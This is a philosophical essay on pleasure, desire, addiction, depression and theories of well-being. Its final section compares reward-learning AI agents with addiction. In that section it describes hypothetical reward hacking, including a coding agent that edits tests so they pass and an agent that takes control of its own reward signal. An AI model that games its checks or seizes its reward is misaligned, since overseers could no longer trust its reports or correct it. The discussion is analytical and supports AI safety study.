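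The rats without dopamine are harder to explain, because the theory requires them to desire the taste already in their mouths. Heathwood can say that they do, because by "desiring" something he means favouring it, or giving it a mental "thumbs up". Incentive salience, by contrast, motivates an animal to cross the cage to the sugar. An animal could lose that motivation and still favour the taste once the sugar was in its mouth, especially if favouring depends on the hedonic hotspots and not on dopamine.

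This saves the theory, but favouring now looks very much like liking under another name. In an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, a scientist makes himself dizzy to study dizziness. Years after giving up the research, he still wants to feel dizzy for its own sake, although the feeling is unpleasant. Heathwood replies that if the scientist favours the feeling for its own sake, he must be attracted to it, so he must like it, and so it must be pleasant to him. This reply is plausible if the scientist favours the feeling, but it fails if he feels only incentive salience, because people can be drawn to something without liking it.

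Carruthers objects that it's unclear what it could mean for someone to desire what they know they already have. Heathwood has a good answer, which is that a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain can want it to be there because the rain will wash it. Carruthers also points out that people enjoy finishing an onerous task without wanting it to continue. That counts against theories that define pleasure as wanting an experience to go on, but Heathwood's theory requires only that the person favour the sensation while it lasts.

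Even if Heathwood is right, his theory does not support psychological hedonism's claim about what people ultimately want. It explains what makes a sensation pleasant, and people could still desire clean cars or healthy children as well. He thinks most hedonists would agree that laboratory evidence, not the meaning of "pleasure", has to settle what people ultimately want.

### Pleasant thoughts and past pleasures

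Carruthers reverses Heathwood's explanation by explaining desire in terms of pleasure. When people imagine the outcome of an option, the brain's valuation systems respond with some pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of the thought, so to desire something is to represent it as pleasant. Carruthers's account is about how people decide, but it suggests how the claim about prospects could be true. Marta might find the thought of cocaine thrilling even though she knows the drug will disappoint her. Garson similarly suggests that L-dopa patients might enjoy the thought of a dose more than the dose itself. And Daniel might make breakfast because he can't bear to think of his daughter going without it.

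The claim that people always act on the most pleasant prospect is still probably false. *Liking versus Wanting* describes someone who takes a break from writing to play solitaire, then starts another game even though they are bored, don't expect to enjoy it, and don't find the thought of going back to work unpleasant. Ditlevsen's horror at her own longing for pills is a more serious example, though she does not describe acting on the longing. Carruthers himself holds that desires also include an automatic urge to act, which leads to action unless the person inhibits it. If so, a strong enough urge could make Marta use cocaine even when the thought of going home was more pleasant.

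The claim is also hard to test without making it true by definition, the risk that Kennett and colleagues saw in claims about reward. Researchers would need to ask people, just before they chose, how pleasant each option was to imagine, and then see how often they chose one that was less pleasant to imagine.

Even the philosopher G. E. Moore, a determined opponent of hedonism, supported the claim about learning. He accepted that "pleasure is always, in part at least, the cause of desire", but "always" is too strong. *Wanting and liking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people and other animals typically develop sexual desire before they have had any sex. The rats in the salt experiment also approached a lever they associated only with a disgusting taste. Garson could say that pleasant fantasies sustain a teenager's desire, but this doesn't explain why the desire began.

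Some people with addiction may be exceptions too. Kennett and colleagues divided their interviewees into those who still used mainly for pleasure, those whose pleasure had faded, and those who said they had never really felt any. One person in the last group remembered trying to stop "pretty much straight away". But others in that group said drugs had dulled pain or made them feel normal, so past relief could have taught them to want the drug.

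The best evidence for the claim about learning comes from Dickinson and Balleine's rats, which kept working for sugar water after acquiring an aversion to it, until they tasted it again. Dickinson concludes that pleasure and displeasure connect an animal's goals to the needs of its body. The rat's goal is the sugar water, and the experience of drinking it raises or lowers the value of that goal. Pleasure can therefore influence what an animal wants even when its goal is something other than pleasure.

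Of the three claims, only this one survives, provided that it covers many desires and not all of them. It also allows for unselfish goals. Daniel may have grown attached to his daughter partly because he enjoyed her company, and he may now simply want her to be all right. Garson's stronger version implies that this desire will soon disappear if Daniel no longer enjoys being with her or imagining her happy. Months of joyless breakfasts would count against that version, but only if Daniel was not avoiding guilt either, because Garson counts the avoidance of pain as pleasure.

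## Are the values people endorse about pleasure?

Even if psychological hedonism is false, people might approve only of what they expect to bring pleasure. A gambler could feel drawn to slot machines he no longer enjoys and still judge every choice by how much enjoyment it offers. Marta endorses giving up cocaine and Daniel endorses looking after his daughter, but both might do so only because they expect it to bring pleasure.

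### Giving up something pleasant

Marta would say she wants to quit cocaine for her sister, her heart and her job. She is willing to lose the little pleasure it still gives her, which looks like evidence that she values other things more than pleasure.

A hedonist can reply that most of a lifetime's pleasure comes from things like family, health and work. Suppose, as before, that in Marta's sixth year of use an evening with cocaine rates 60 out of 100 and an evening without it rates 25. If she uses it twice a week, her weekly total is 245. If she quits and her evenings recover to 50, the total rises to 350. Even if her evenings stay at 25 for the first twelve weeks, she makes up the lost pleasure in the eight weeks after that. So Marta could have decided to quit for the sake of pleasure alone.

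A better test is a case where refusing a drug leaves someone with less pleasure over the rest of their life. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric and confused. Freud had little time left in which clear thinking could bring him enough pleasure to make up for refusing the drugs.

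His choice counts against the view that people endorse only pleasure. It does not show that he valued anything outside his own mind, because thinking clearly is also an experience. To find out whether Marta values anything outside hers, we could ask if she would be just as satisfied if her sister only pretended to forgive her and Marta never found out. If she would rather have real forgiveness, she values something that makes no difference to how her life feels.

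### Valuing something without enjoying it

Parfit describes a thought experiment that some hedonists use to support their view. They ask whether knowledge or an awareness of beauty would be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. They answer no, and conclude that the value must lie in the enjoyment. Anhedonia comes close to a real-life version of this experiment, because people who have it can tell us whether things still seem worthwhile.

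In *Depression and the Good* (2023), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Brendan de Kenessey describes visiting the Grand Canyon during his first episode of depression. He felt nothing at the view, which looked as flat as painted scenery. He writes that depressed people can still believe that good things are good and want them for the people they love, but "can't experience the goodness of good things". This fits Dickson and colleagues' finding that depressed people rated their goals just as important as other people rated theirs.

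A hedonist could explain in several ways why Daniel still thinks his mornings are worthwhile. He may expect to recover and enjoy his daughter's company later. He may be repeating a judgement he formed when he enjoyed the mornings. Or he may value his daughter's pleasure. On this last explanation, people can value other people's pleasure as well as their own, but pleasure is still all they value. We could test this by asking Daniel whether he would give his daughter a drug that kept her contented for life but left her unable to learn or make friends. If he refused, he would want more for her than pleasure.

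People with anhedonia also mourn the pleasure they have lost. A father whose daughter is thriving may grieve that he feels nothing when she reads to him. He would have no reason to grieve if pleasure were merely a by-product of getting what one values. But he may miss either the pleasant feeling itself or the sense it gave him of how good such moments were. De Kenessey emphasizes the sense of goodness. He discusses Immanuel Kant's example of a philanthropist who is too miserable to feel sympathy but helps others out of duty. De Kenessey thinks that something is broken in this man's relationship with the good, however admirable his actions are. A pill that produced pleasant feelings at random would not repair it.

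Some depressed people stop finding anything worthwhile. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) quotes Leo Tolstoy's account of a time when he had no wishes he could consider reasonable. He wrote that if a fairy had offered to grant his desires, he would not have known what to ask for. A hedonist would expect this when pleasure disappears. But Tolstoy had also concluded that life was meaningless, which could have taken away both his pleasure and his wishes.

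These observations bear on three accounts of what people endorse for its own sake. The hedonist account is that people endorse only pleasure and freedom from pain, whether their own or other people's. The pluralist account is that they endorse pleasure and other things. The non-hedonist account is that they endorse only other things, and that pleasure matters at most because it helps people get them.

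| Observation | Hedonist | Pluralist | Non-hedonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rejects a drug that would reduce lifetime pleasure | Expected | Expected | Expected if the drug also harms something they value |
| Someone knowingly rejects a drug that would increase lifetime pleasure | Not expected | Possible if the drug costs them something else | Expected if the drug costs them anything else |
| Someone values an activity that they know will never bring anyone pleasure or relief | Not expected | Possible | Possible |
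| Someone whose other goals are going well mourns lost pleasure | Expected | Expected | Expected only if the pleasure was useful to them |

Marta's decision to quit fits all three accounts. Pluralism fits the cases best overall, because the hedonist account does not easily explain Freud's refusal of painkillers and the non-hedonist account does not easily explain grief for lost pleasure. But this evidence comes from a few people's choices and testimony. Dickson and colleagues asked depressed people how important their goals were, but not whether those goals would still matter if they never brought anyone pleasure.

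### A drug that satisfies a desire every morning

On a desire theory of well-being, what is good for people depends on what they want, and addiction is a hard test for this view. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. The person then wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it will become very painful if they don't satisfy it within an hour. They have plenty of the drug, so they satisfy the desire at once. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of the day goes on as it would have anyway.

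This case is a problem for theories that add up a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtract the frustrated ones. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10, and the person's desire not to be addicted has a strength of 3 (invented numbers). Each day adds 10 and subtracts 3, so on these theories a year of addiction makes the person's life better by 7 × 365, or 2,555 units. It is very hard to believe that whoever injected them benefited them, because all they have gained is a daily chore. A hedonist about well-being avoids this result, since the drug brings no pleasure.

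Parfit shows that we can't solve this problem by ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have. Someone in agony intensely wants it to stop, and would prefer not to have this desire, because they would prefer not to be in agony. Ignoring the desire would imply that the agony isn't bad for them.

A defender of the repair could instead borrow Frankfurt's idea and count only desires that people want to act on. Someone in agony wants to act on their desire for relief, so the agony again counts as bad for them. But the person with the drug also wants to act on the morning desire, to avoid the pain that would otherwise follow. So the defender would have to count only desires for things people endorse for their own sake. That handles both cases but leaves out babies, who can suffer without endorsing anything.

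Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. A person who wakes each morning wanting a drug would prefer never to have become addicted, and would later prefer to be cured. These preferences already take the morning desires into account, so Parfit does not count those desires again. He also compares fifty superb years with an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living, each day containing a few small pleasures. If we add up daily satisfactions, the long life eventually comes out better, but Parfit would prefer the fifty years.

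Global preferences fit the way Marta thinks about quitting. She asks whether she wants a life with cocaine in it, rather than adding up individual Fridays. But people's preferences about their lives are not always about their own good. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto themselves. They prefer this outcome overall, but it is not the best one for them. A theory that adds up desires can explain why, because the dead person loses the satisfactions they would have had. Heathwood points out that a theory of global preferences seems unable to explain this. Similarly, a woman who gives up work she loves to nurse her father might prefer that life as a whole even though it is worse for her.

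### Counting only what attracts us

Heathwood proposes a different restriction, based on two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, wanting something is just being disposed to act to get it, and people want to do whatever they do voluntarily. In the other sense, which he calls genuine attraction, people want something when it appeals to them, meaning that they feel at least some enthusiasm for it and tend to view the prospect with pleasure. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being.

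Heathwood illustrates the difference with an example from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man longs to go out and smell the country flowers. Then he gets a note from a deeply depressed acquaintance who needs company, and he goes to see him with a sinking heart. In the behavioural sense, the man wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk, because he chose to visit. But only the walk attracted him, so on Heathwood's theory he gave up something that would have been good for him.

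If the person merely feels compelled to take Parfit's drug, as Quinn's Radioman feels compelled to switch on radios, then satisfying the desire does them no good. If the drug appeals to them every morning, Heathwood accepts that they benefit. Because the drug has no side effects and is easy to get, he thinks it is more like a new food or hobby than an addiction.

Real cravings cause harm, and people often resist them. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month resisting almost constant cravings because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet the month is miserable. Heathwood explains this by treating the cravings as genuine attraction and the desire not to smoke as merely behavioural. Quitting normally leads to better health later. But if the smoker died of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, quitting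 would only have made his last month worse.

This is a plausible account of Marta's first weeks without cocaine. It also implies that what she endorses can be the opposite of what benefits her at the time. If her desire to stop is like the smoker's, satisfying it doesn't benefit her during those weeks, and frustrating the craving she rejects makes them worse.

But incentive salience doesn't clearly fit either of Heathwood's categories. It feels urgent, so it is more than a disposition to act, but it can occur without enthusiasm, as Tove Ditlevsen's horror at her longing for pills suggests. It is therefore unclear whether, on Heathwood's theory, satisfying such a craving does a person any good.

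The theory also implies that if nothing about making breakfast appeals to Daniel, making it is not good for him in itself. But Heathwood allows for desires for other people's good, so if the thought of his daughter growing up happy still appeals to Daniel, her happiness is good for him, and breakfast contributes to it. If he acts only out of duty or dread, he may be sacrificing his own good for hers. Ayars similarly argues in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* that activity motivated by attraction adds to a good life in a way that activity driven by aversion does not.

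Daniel isn't wrong to endorse the mornings, even if they do him no good. People can reasonably approve of a goal that is bad for them, as the person at the trolley lever does.

### When depression removes desire

Depression can also weaken attraction itself, and *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* (Tully, 2017) argues that it sometimes removes desires. When a person stops enjoying an activity, they look forward to it less, lose the motivation to do it and may eventually stop wanting it. If this happened with everything, the person would have no desires left to satisfy or frustrate.

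Tully thinks this has happened to real people. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl described prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks, ignored meals and roll calls, and accepted punishment without seeming to feel it. If they had no desires, a simple desire theory implies that beating them did not harm them and that freedom would not have benefited them. Tully finds these implications absurd. Andrew Spaid's *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* (2020) presents a less extreme version of the problem. Spaid argues that depressed people want very little but get most of what they want, so the theory seems to imply that they are fairly well off.

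A desire theorist might appeal to what the prisoners would want if they were fully informed and rational. Tully replies that information and reasoning cannot create a desire out of nothing. The theorist might then appeal to past desires, such as a prisoner's earlier wish to be with his family. Tully replies that failing to fulfill a childhood wish to be an astronaut does not make someone worse off. This comparison is not entirely fair, because a wish suppressed by depression may return when the person recovers, while an outgrown wish will not.

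Tully tests the idea that depression only hides desires by imagining that he loses his taste for lasagne, his favourite food, during a mild depression. A friend makes it for him, but he neither wants nor enjoys it. He can't see how the meal benefits him, even if he still has a hidden desire for lasagne.

Mariqueo-Russell answers that he may have wanted to enjoy the lasagne, not just to eat it. If so, eating it without pleasure doesn't satisfy his desire. This explains how people with anhedonia can be badly off while apparently getting what they want. It also suggests that pleasure is part of what people want in many everyday activities. But it isn't part of everything they want, since people who write wills, for example, have desires about what happens after they die.

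Mariqueo-Russell also argues that many desires survive depression but stop motivating people. One example, from Swartzer (2015), is a father who had electroshock therapy hoping to be well enough to attend his son's wedding. When the day came, he couldn't get out of bed. He said it broke his heart, which would be strange if he had stopped wanting to go. De Kenessey likewise rejects the idea that severely depressed people want nothing, because he desperately wanted to get out of bed when he couldn't.

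These replies do not help with someone who really has no desires. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that depression deprives such a person of desires they would otherwise have formed and satisfied. That explains why they are worse off than they could have been, but not why their life is going badly. Mariqueo-Russell accepts that this explanation is not enough for Frankl's prisoners.

It is hard to know how many such people there are. The prisoners were starving and exhausted, so they might have lain still and ignored threats even though they wanted to live. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only for depressed people who have no feelings at all, which weakens the objection. Someone who is miserable, after all, presumably wants the misery to stop.

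Hedonism about well-being has the same difficulty with a person who feels nothing. It implies that a life without pleasure or pain is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so the objection gives no reason to prefer hedonism to a desire theory. Tully suggests that an objective list theory, on which some things are good or bad for people whatever they want, might do better. On this theory, the prisoners were badly off because they lacked freedom, friendship and most other good things.

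### Combining pleasure and desire

When hedonists imagine knowledge without enjoyment or desire, they find nothing valuable left. Parfit thinks this doesn't show that knowledge itself contributes nothing, just as a fire going out without oxygen doesn't show that the wood contributes nothing. He suggests that love, knowledge and similar goods may benefit people only when they also want and enjoy them, and that pleasure in many other things may have no value.

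Philosophers call theories like this hybrid theories. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes them as holding that something benefits a person only if it is objectively valuable and the person has a favourable attitude toward it. These theories don't count satisfying trivial or harmful desires as a benefit, but they still imply that nothing can benefit someone who has no favourable attitudes left.

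Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, combines pleasure with a person's attitudes in another way. On this view, if someone is disposed to take pleasure in a thing, the thing itself is good for them, not only the pleasure. Pallies imagines an inexperienced violinist who would be thrilled to have everyone at a party listening. If they are all listening, that is good for her, even if she is too absorbed in playing to notice.

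Pallies imagines an addict who can release a drug into their blood by pressing a button on their wrist. The addict has regular urges to press it but takes no pleasure in the drug or in the thought of it, so they want the drug without liking it. According to the theory, satisfying these urges doesn't make the addict better off than someone who has no urges and no drug.

Pallies argues that endorsement without pleasure is not enough either. In one example, Eva's parents always told her that it was better to walk through the park than through the city. As an adult, she values her park walks and believes they are good for her, but she has never enjoyed or looked forward to them. If she gradually stopped valuing them, she would not seem to lose anything.

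Eva is an easy case, because her route to work is trivial and she took her opinion of it from her parents. If Daniel gradually stopped valuing his daughter's welfare, he would seem to lose a great deal, whether or not he enjoyed her company. Pallies could explain this in two ways. The theory allows that some things may be good for people whatever their attitudes, and being a good father could be one of them. Or Daniel may still be disposed to take pleasure in his daughter's life, but depression is blocking the pleasure for now. During the illness, though, it may be impossible to tell whether he still has this disposition or depression has destroyed it.

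The choice between pleasure and desire may also matter less than it seems. Heathwood (2005) explains pleasure in terms of desire, so he argues in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the best desire theory and the best form of hedonism are equivalent.

### Can we trust what people endorse when they are ill?

Craving can make Marta believe for an hour that using cocaine is a good idea, and depression can distort judgement for months. Mariqueo-Russell discusses Spaid's fictional patient Jane, who understands that treatment would give her back the desires and joys most people have, but refuses it because she believes nothing is worth doing.

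Jane and Daniel are both depressed, so we can't simply dismiss her judgement as a symptom and accept his as sincere. A value that survives depression is not always sound. De Kenessey, for example, wanted to be known as a great philosopher, like Kant or Plato, and could not accept that this wasn't happening. He now thinks this goal was at the root of his depression, and he began to recover only when he let it go.

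A better approach is to ask whether each endorsement depends on false beliefs and whether the person would keep it if their condition changed. Daniel valued his daughter's welfare before he became ill and will probably still value it if he recovers. Marta's Friday judgement disappears with the craving. Jane's judgement is harder to assess because she is right about what treatment would do but doesn't care about the result.

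Parfit argues that we should compare the lives open to a person by considering what preferences they would have in each, and how strong those preferences would be. Jane would be indifferent to having refused treatment, but would probably be very glad to have accepted it. On Parfit's theory, the treated life is therefore better for her, although she now rejects it.

This method is risky when a change causes the person to approve of it. A drug might turn someone into Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his craving, while without the drug he would have been only mildly glad to have avoided the craving. Parfit's comparison would then favour the drug. We therefore need to know why the person would be glad. Jane would probably be glad because she could enjoy her friends and her work again, and if she valued these before her illness, her reason does not come from the treatment, whereas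 the willing addict's only reason may be the craving that the drug gave him.

Healthy people may also have a biased view of pleasure. People who enjoy most of what they value may find it hard to imagine valuing something they don't enjoy, while people with anhedonia may have forgotten how much enjoyment added. Those who have recovered have experienced both conditions, so their opinions deserve particular weight, although mood also affects what people remember.

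If recovered patients consistently said that they had valued their children for the children's own sake throughout a joyless year, that would be strong evidence that people value more than pleasure. It would not refute hedonism about well-being, because Daniel could value his daughter for her own sake even if the mornings did him no good.

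## Is a reward-seeking agent like a person with an addiction?

Developers train many AI systems with a number called a reward signal, and some of these systems learn to raise the number without doing the intended task. Addictive drugs also act on a system that learns from rewards. Researchers have therefore used learning algorithms to explain addiction, and addiction to predict how AI agents will behave. But the word "reward" can mean something Marta enjoys or a number that changes what a program does next time.

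### Learning from a number

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. A robot might learn to clean floors by repeating four steps thousands of times:

1. The robot's sensors register a situation, such as a crumb by the door.
2. Its policy, the part of the program that selects actions, selects one.
3. The training software scores the result, for example 1 if the crumb has gone and 0 if it hasn't. This score is the reward signal.
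4. The software adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a better score than expected become more likely in similar situations.

Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of future reward, which supplies the expectation in the fourth step. These agents learn from prediction errors, as animals seem to. Pleasure can occur without this learning signal. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a soda machine. If you pay for one soda and get exactly one, the prediction error is zero and you have nothing to learn, but you still enjoy the soda.

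The robot may have no way of detecting its reward signal, because only the training software needs it. Training also usually ends, after which the policy stays fixed and the robot can keep cleaning even though nobody is scoring it.

### A signal that expectation cannot cancel

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish asked what would happen if a drug could produce a prediction error chemically. Cocaine raises dopamine directly. If dopamine carries the prediction error, every dose should register as better than expected, however well the user knows what to expect. Redish's rule for learning about a drug is:

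δ = max{γᵈ[R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S) + D(S′), D(S′)}

V(S) ← V(S) + αδ

S is the situation before the drug arrives and S′ the situation afterwards. V is learned value, R is the drug's ordinary reward, γᵈ discounts for a delay of length d, and α is the learning rate. D is the extra dopamine from the drug's chemistry. The error δ is the larger of the two quantities in the "max", so it can never fall below D. For other rewards, Redish uses the ordinary rule, with no D and no minimum.

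In this invented example, food and a drug each have an ordinary reward of 10, and the drug has a D of 2. The learning rate is 0.5, both values start at zero, there is no delay, and nothing after the reward matters.

| Trial | Food: error | Food: value afterwards | Drug: error | Drug: value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3 | 10.5 |
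| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 2 | 12.5 |

The value of the food levels off at 10, because the error shrinks as the expectation improves. The value of the drug passes 10 on the third trial and then rises by 1 with every dose, reaching 107.5 after a hundred. Without the minimum on the error, the drug's value would level off at 12, as it would for a food worth 12.

In Redish's simulations D was only a fortieth of the ordinary reward, but the agents still became hard to deter. When the cost of both rewards rose, they cut back on the drug about half as steeply as on the natural reward. They would give up the drug for a large enough alternative, as some people do for prizes, but the more often they had taken the drug, the larger the alternative had to be. Redish thought it highly unlikely that the drug's value grows without limit, since the brain adapts to drugs. He found similar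 behaviour, with finite values, when each dose made dopamine one per cent less effective.

Redish also said that the error is not pleasure, and that learned value is closer to wanting than to liking. His model therefore offers another explanation of how wanting can outgrow liking. But in the model, wanting increases through repeated learning about the drug, so it can't explain sudden changes in wanting like the one in the salt experiment.

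### Tests of the model

Redish predicted that blocking, a common effect in animal learning, should not occur with drugs. Suppose a rat learns that a tone predicts food, and then hears the tone together with a click before the same food. It usually learns little about the click, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to learn from. On Redish's account, a drug always produces a prediction error, so if the reward were a drug instead of food, the rat should learn about the click too.

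In 2013 Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues prevented blocking by activating rats' dopamine neurons with light, but experiments with real drugs have had mixed results. Redish reports that Panlilio and colleagues, who ran the first test in 2007, found normal blocking with a drug as the reward.

Jaffe and colleagues then compared food with nicotine in 134 rats, in *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* (2014). One cue came with the reward for ten days, and a second cue joined it for four more. Later, the rats could press a lever to get the second cue. Those trained with food made 59 per cent of their presses on that lever if the first cue had already predicted the food, and 69 per cent if it had not. Those trained with nicotine showed no significant difference. According to Redish, most of the nicotine rats did show blocking, and only those that responded strongly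 to nicotine did not. This would fit the fact that only some people who try a drug become addicted, but the lack of a significant difference in a subgroup is weak evidence.

Another experiment is clearer evidence against the model. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The rats pressed the remaining lever less, although under Redish's rule it should have kept gaining value, because even a small dose produces a positive error.

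Lehmann, Miller and colleagues tested the central prediction in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) by recording from dopamine neurons. Rats heard one sound before sugar solution, another before an infusion of the fast-acting opioid remifentanil, and a third that was followed by nothing. If the drug's value had grown without limit, the neurons should have responded most to the opioid sound. But in 21 neurons, the responses to the sugar and opioid sounds did not differ significantly, although the rats would work harder for the opioid than for the sugar.

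In a second experiment, one sound signalled water and another signalled the same water plus remifentanil. Neurons responded slightly more to the sound for water plus the drug, but this was also true in rats that had only ever received salt water instead of the drug. In rats with a history of opioids, neurons responded more to both sounds. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids make dopamine neurons more responsive to cues in general, including those for ordinary rewards.

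These results make runaway learning an unlikely explanation of opioid addiction. They are less decisive about cocaine, the drug Redish had in mind. Also, a neuron's firing does not directly measure how much dopamine it releases. Redish now regards faulty prediction errors as one of several problems that can lead to addiction, along with habits that form too quickly and false beliefs about what a drug will do.

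The model also leaves out Marta's wish to stop. In its simplest version, the drug is the best available option from the user's own point of view every time they choose it, as Keiflin and Janak point out in *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction* (2015). Keramati and Gutkin's *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (2012) adds a conflict by giving a simulated agent several levels of decision. Upper levels choose between broad options, such as smoking or not smoking, and lower levels choose specific actions, such as reaching for the packet. The drug gradually gains a high value at the lower levels while its value at the upper levels stays low. Their later version, *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013), also accounts for blocking with drugs and explains why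 punishment might deter a new user but not a long-term one.

### Does reward become the goal?

Suppose the cleaning robot can now reach the computer that scores it. It could pick up the crumbs, or it could leave them and make the computer record a 1. We can't tell from its training record which it will do, because clean floors and high scores always occurred together.

There is a good argument that the robot will go on cleaning. Reward strengthens whatever in the policy produced the rewarded action. If the robot cleaned in response to crumbs, training makes that response more reliable, and it need not create any interest in the score. Training selects for policies that get the floor clean just as strongly as for policies that score highly. Selection for a result also need not create a desire for it, since evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet many people use contraception.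 A robot that can plan might even avoid the scoring computer. If it aims at clean floors and can foresee that altering its score would make it stop cleaning, it has a reason to keep away, as a devoted parent has a reason not to try heroin.

This argument is weaker for agents that can detect their rewards or reason about them. Imagine a task with two buttons, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network learns to press left, and keeps pressing left if the reward moves to the right button. But suppose developers give a network a record of its past rewards and train it on many rounds in which the rewarded button changes. It can learn to switch after a few failures without further training, so its behaviour follows the reward. Language models also start reinforcement learning with a lot of knowledge about tests and graders from the text they were trained on. Reasoning about the grader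 can therefore earn reward early on, and training can then strengthen that reasoning.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent would have a reason to take control of its reward. Their agent treats rewards as information about what its goal is. For the robot, a score of 1 might mean that clean floors are good, or that receiving a 1 is good. Clean floors followed by 1s fit both hypotheses. If the robot forces the computer to record a 1 while the floor is dirty, it still achieves its goal under the second hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute that hypothesis, so the agent has an incentive to wirehead. They discuss several remedies, such as making agents short-sighted or training them to imitate people, but have concerns about these too.

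The argument for continued cleaning concerns what training does to a policy, whereas Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that is already trying to work out what its rewards stand for. Both could be correct. The practical disagreement is about how often training produces agents that reason this way.

Human addiction is some evidence that strong reinforcement doesn't have to make the reward signal itself the goal. Marta craves cocaine, and she could do so even if she had never heard of dopamine. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that learns and plans much as a brain does, and a person who rewards it by pressing a button it can see. After a few presses, he expects the AI to want the button pressed, as someone who has had a few doses of an addictive drug wants another. Knowing about the button would not be enough, just as people do not become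 addicted to a drug by hearing that it exists. The AI's goal in this example is the button press, an event in the world that comes just before the reward.

A reader objected that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, so the AI might also try to get rid of its attachment to the button. Byrnes replied that people have this wish because they have other drives, which the developers in his scenario would first remove from the AI. He compared the result to clinical depression, in which music, curiosity and popularity all lose their appeal, so nothing would compete with the button. The comparison fits a depressed man who still craves whisky, but it fits Daniel badly, because his concern for his daughter's welfare would still compete with any button. Byrnes also noted that, unlike many people with addictions, an AI might feel drawn to the button without feeling anxious in its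 absence.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether AI systems should promote the outcomes that people's brains treat as rewards when they learn. He finds some reason to think that this would help people lead good lives, but also considerable uncertainty, because so much about human psychology remains unresolved. In Marta's case, an AI with this aim would have a reason to bring her cocaine if cocaine counts as one of her rewards, but not if it only interferes with the system that registers rewards. The AI's designers would need a way to tell which is true.

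### Drug squares and effort costs

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) tried to reproduce features of mental disorders in small artificial agents. The agents were trained to reach a goal in simple grids by turning and moving forward one square at a time. For addiction, Prasad added a "drug" square, opposite the goal, that repeatedly gave a bonus. For depression, every forward move reduced the agent's reward. The averages below come from ten training runs at each strength of the bonus or penalty.

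| | No bonus or cost | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the drug square | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Share of actions that moved forward | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Prasad designed the rewards to induce both behaviours, so the figures mainly confirm that the agents learned what the rewards favoured. The agent could receive the goal reward only once but could keep collecting the bonus. If the goal were worth 1 and the bonus 0.1 per step (invented numbers), an agent that stayed on the drug square for 50 steps would collect 5. Staying there would be the best policy for the reward it received, and its learning would have worked correctly. In Redish's model, by contrast, the drug corrupts the error signal, so the agent learns to value the drug more highly than the reward it delivers.

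The depression setting has a similar limitation, because it does not represent someone who reaches the goal and no longer enjoys it. The goal gave the same reward as before, but reaching it carried a larger penalty. This resembles the finding that some depressed people are more sensitive to effort. The setting is an extreme version, since most depressed people still work for rewards.

Prasad also removed the bonus or the movement penalty from the most severely affected agents and continued training them. Without the bonus, agents spent no time on the drug square, while agents that still received it spent 0.68 of their time there. This recovery was much easier than most human ones, since people often relapse long after they stop using a drug. The agents that had stopped moving recovered only partly, and moved forward in 20 per cent of their actions. An agent that stands still cannot learn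 that moving is no longer penalised. Behavioural activation addresses a similar problem in depressed patients. This part of the experiment had only five runs.

Prasad obtained the same two patterns with agents that saw three-dimensional scenes, and calls them a double dissociation. The bonus increased drug-seeking without reducing movement, and the penalty stopped movement without causing drug-seeking. But the two behaviours followed from two different rewards. Neither the grid experiments nor the three-dimensional ones measured pleasure, so they can't show that pleasure and pursuit vary independently. Prasad describes the results as "computational analogies, not clinical equivalences".

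### Comparing Marta with a coding agent

Reward hacking is a more realistic case than a drug square. For example, a coding agent might be asked to fix a faulty program, with a grader that checks only whether a set of tests passes. The agent edits the tests until they do.

| Marta | The coding agent | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine raises dopamine directly | Editing the tests earns a high score | Partly, since both get the signal without the usual achievement |
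| The bar sets off a pull that her beliefs do not control | Something about the task leads the agent to edit the tests | Well only if the editing does not depend on beliefs about the grader |
| The drug gives her little pleasure | Nobody knows of any pleasure | No established match |
| She endorses quitting | The developer wants a working program | Badly, unless the agent has this goal too |
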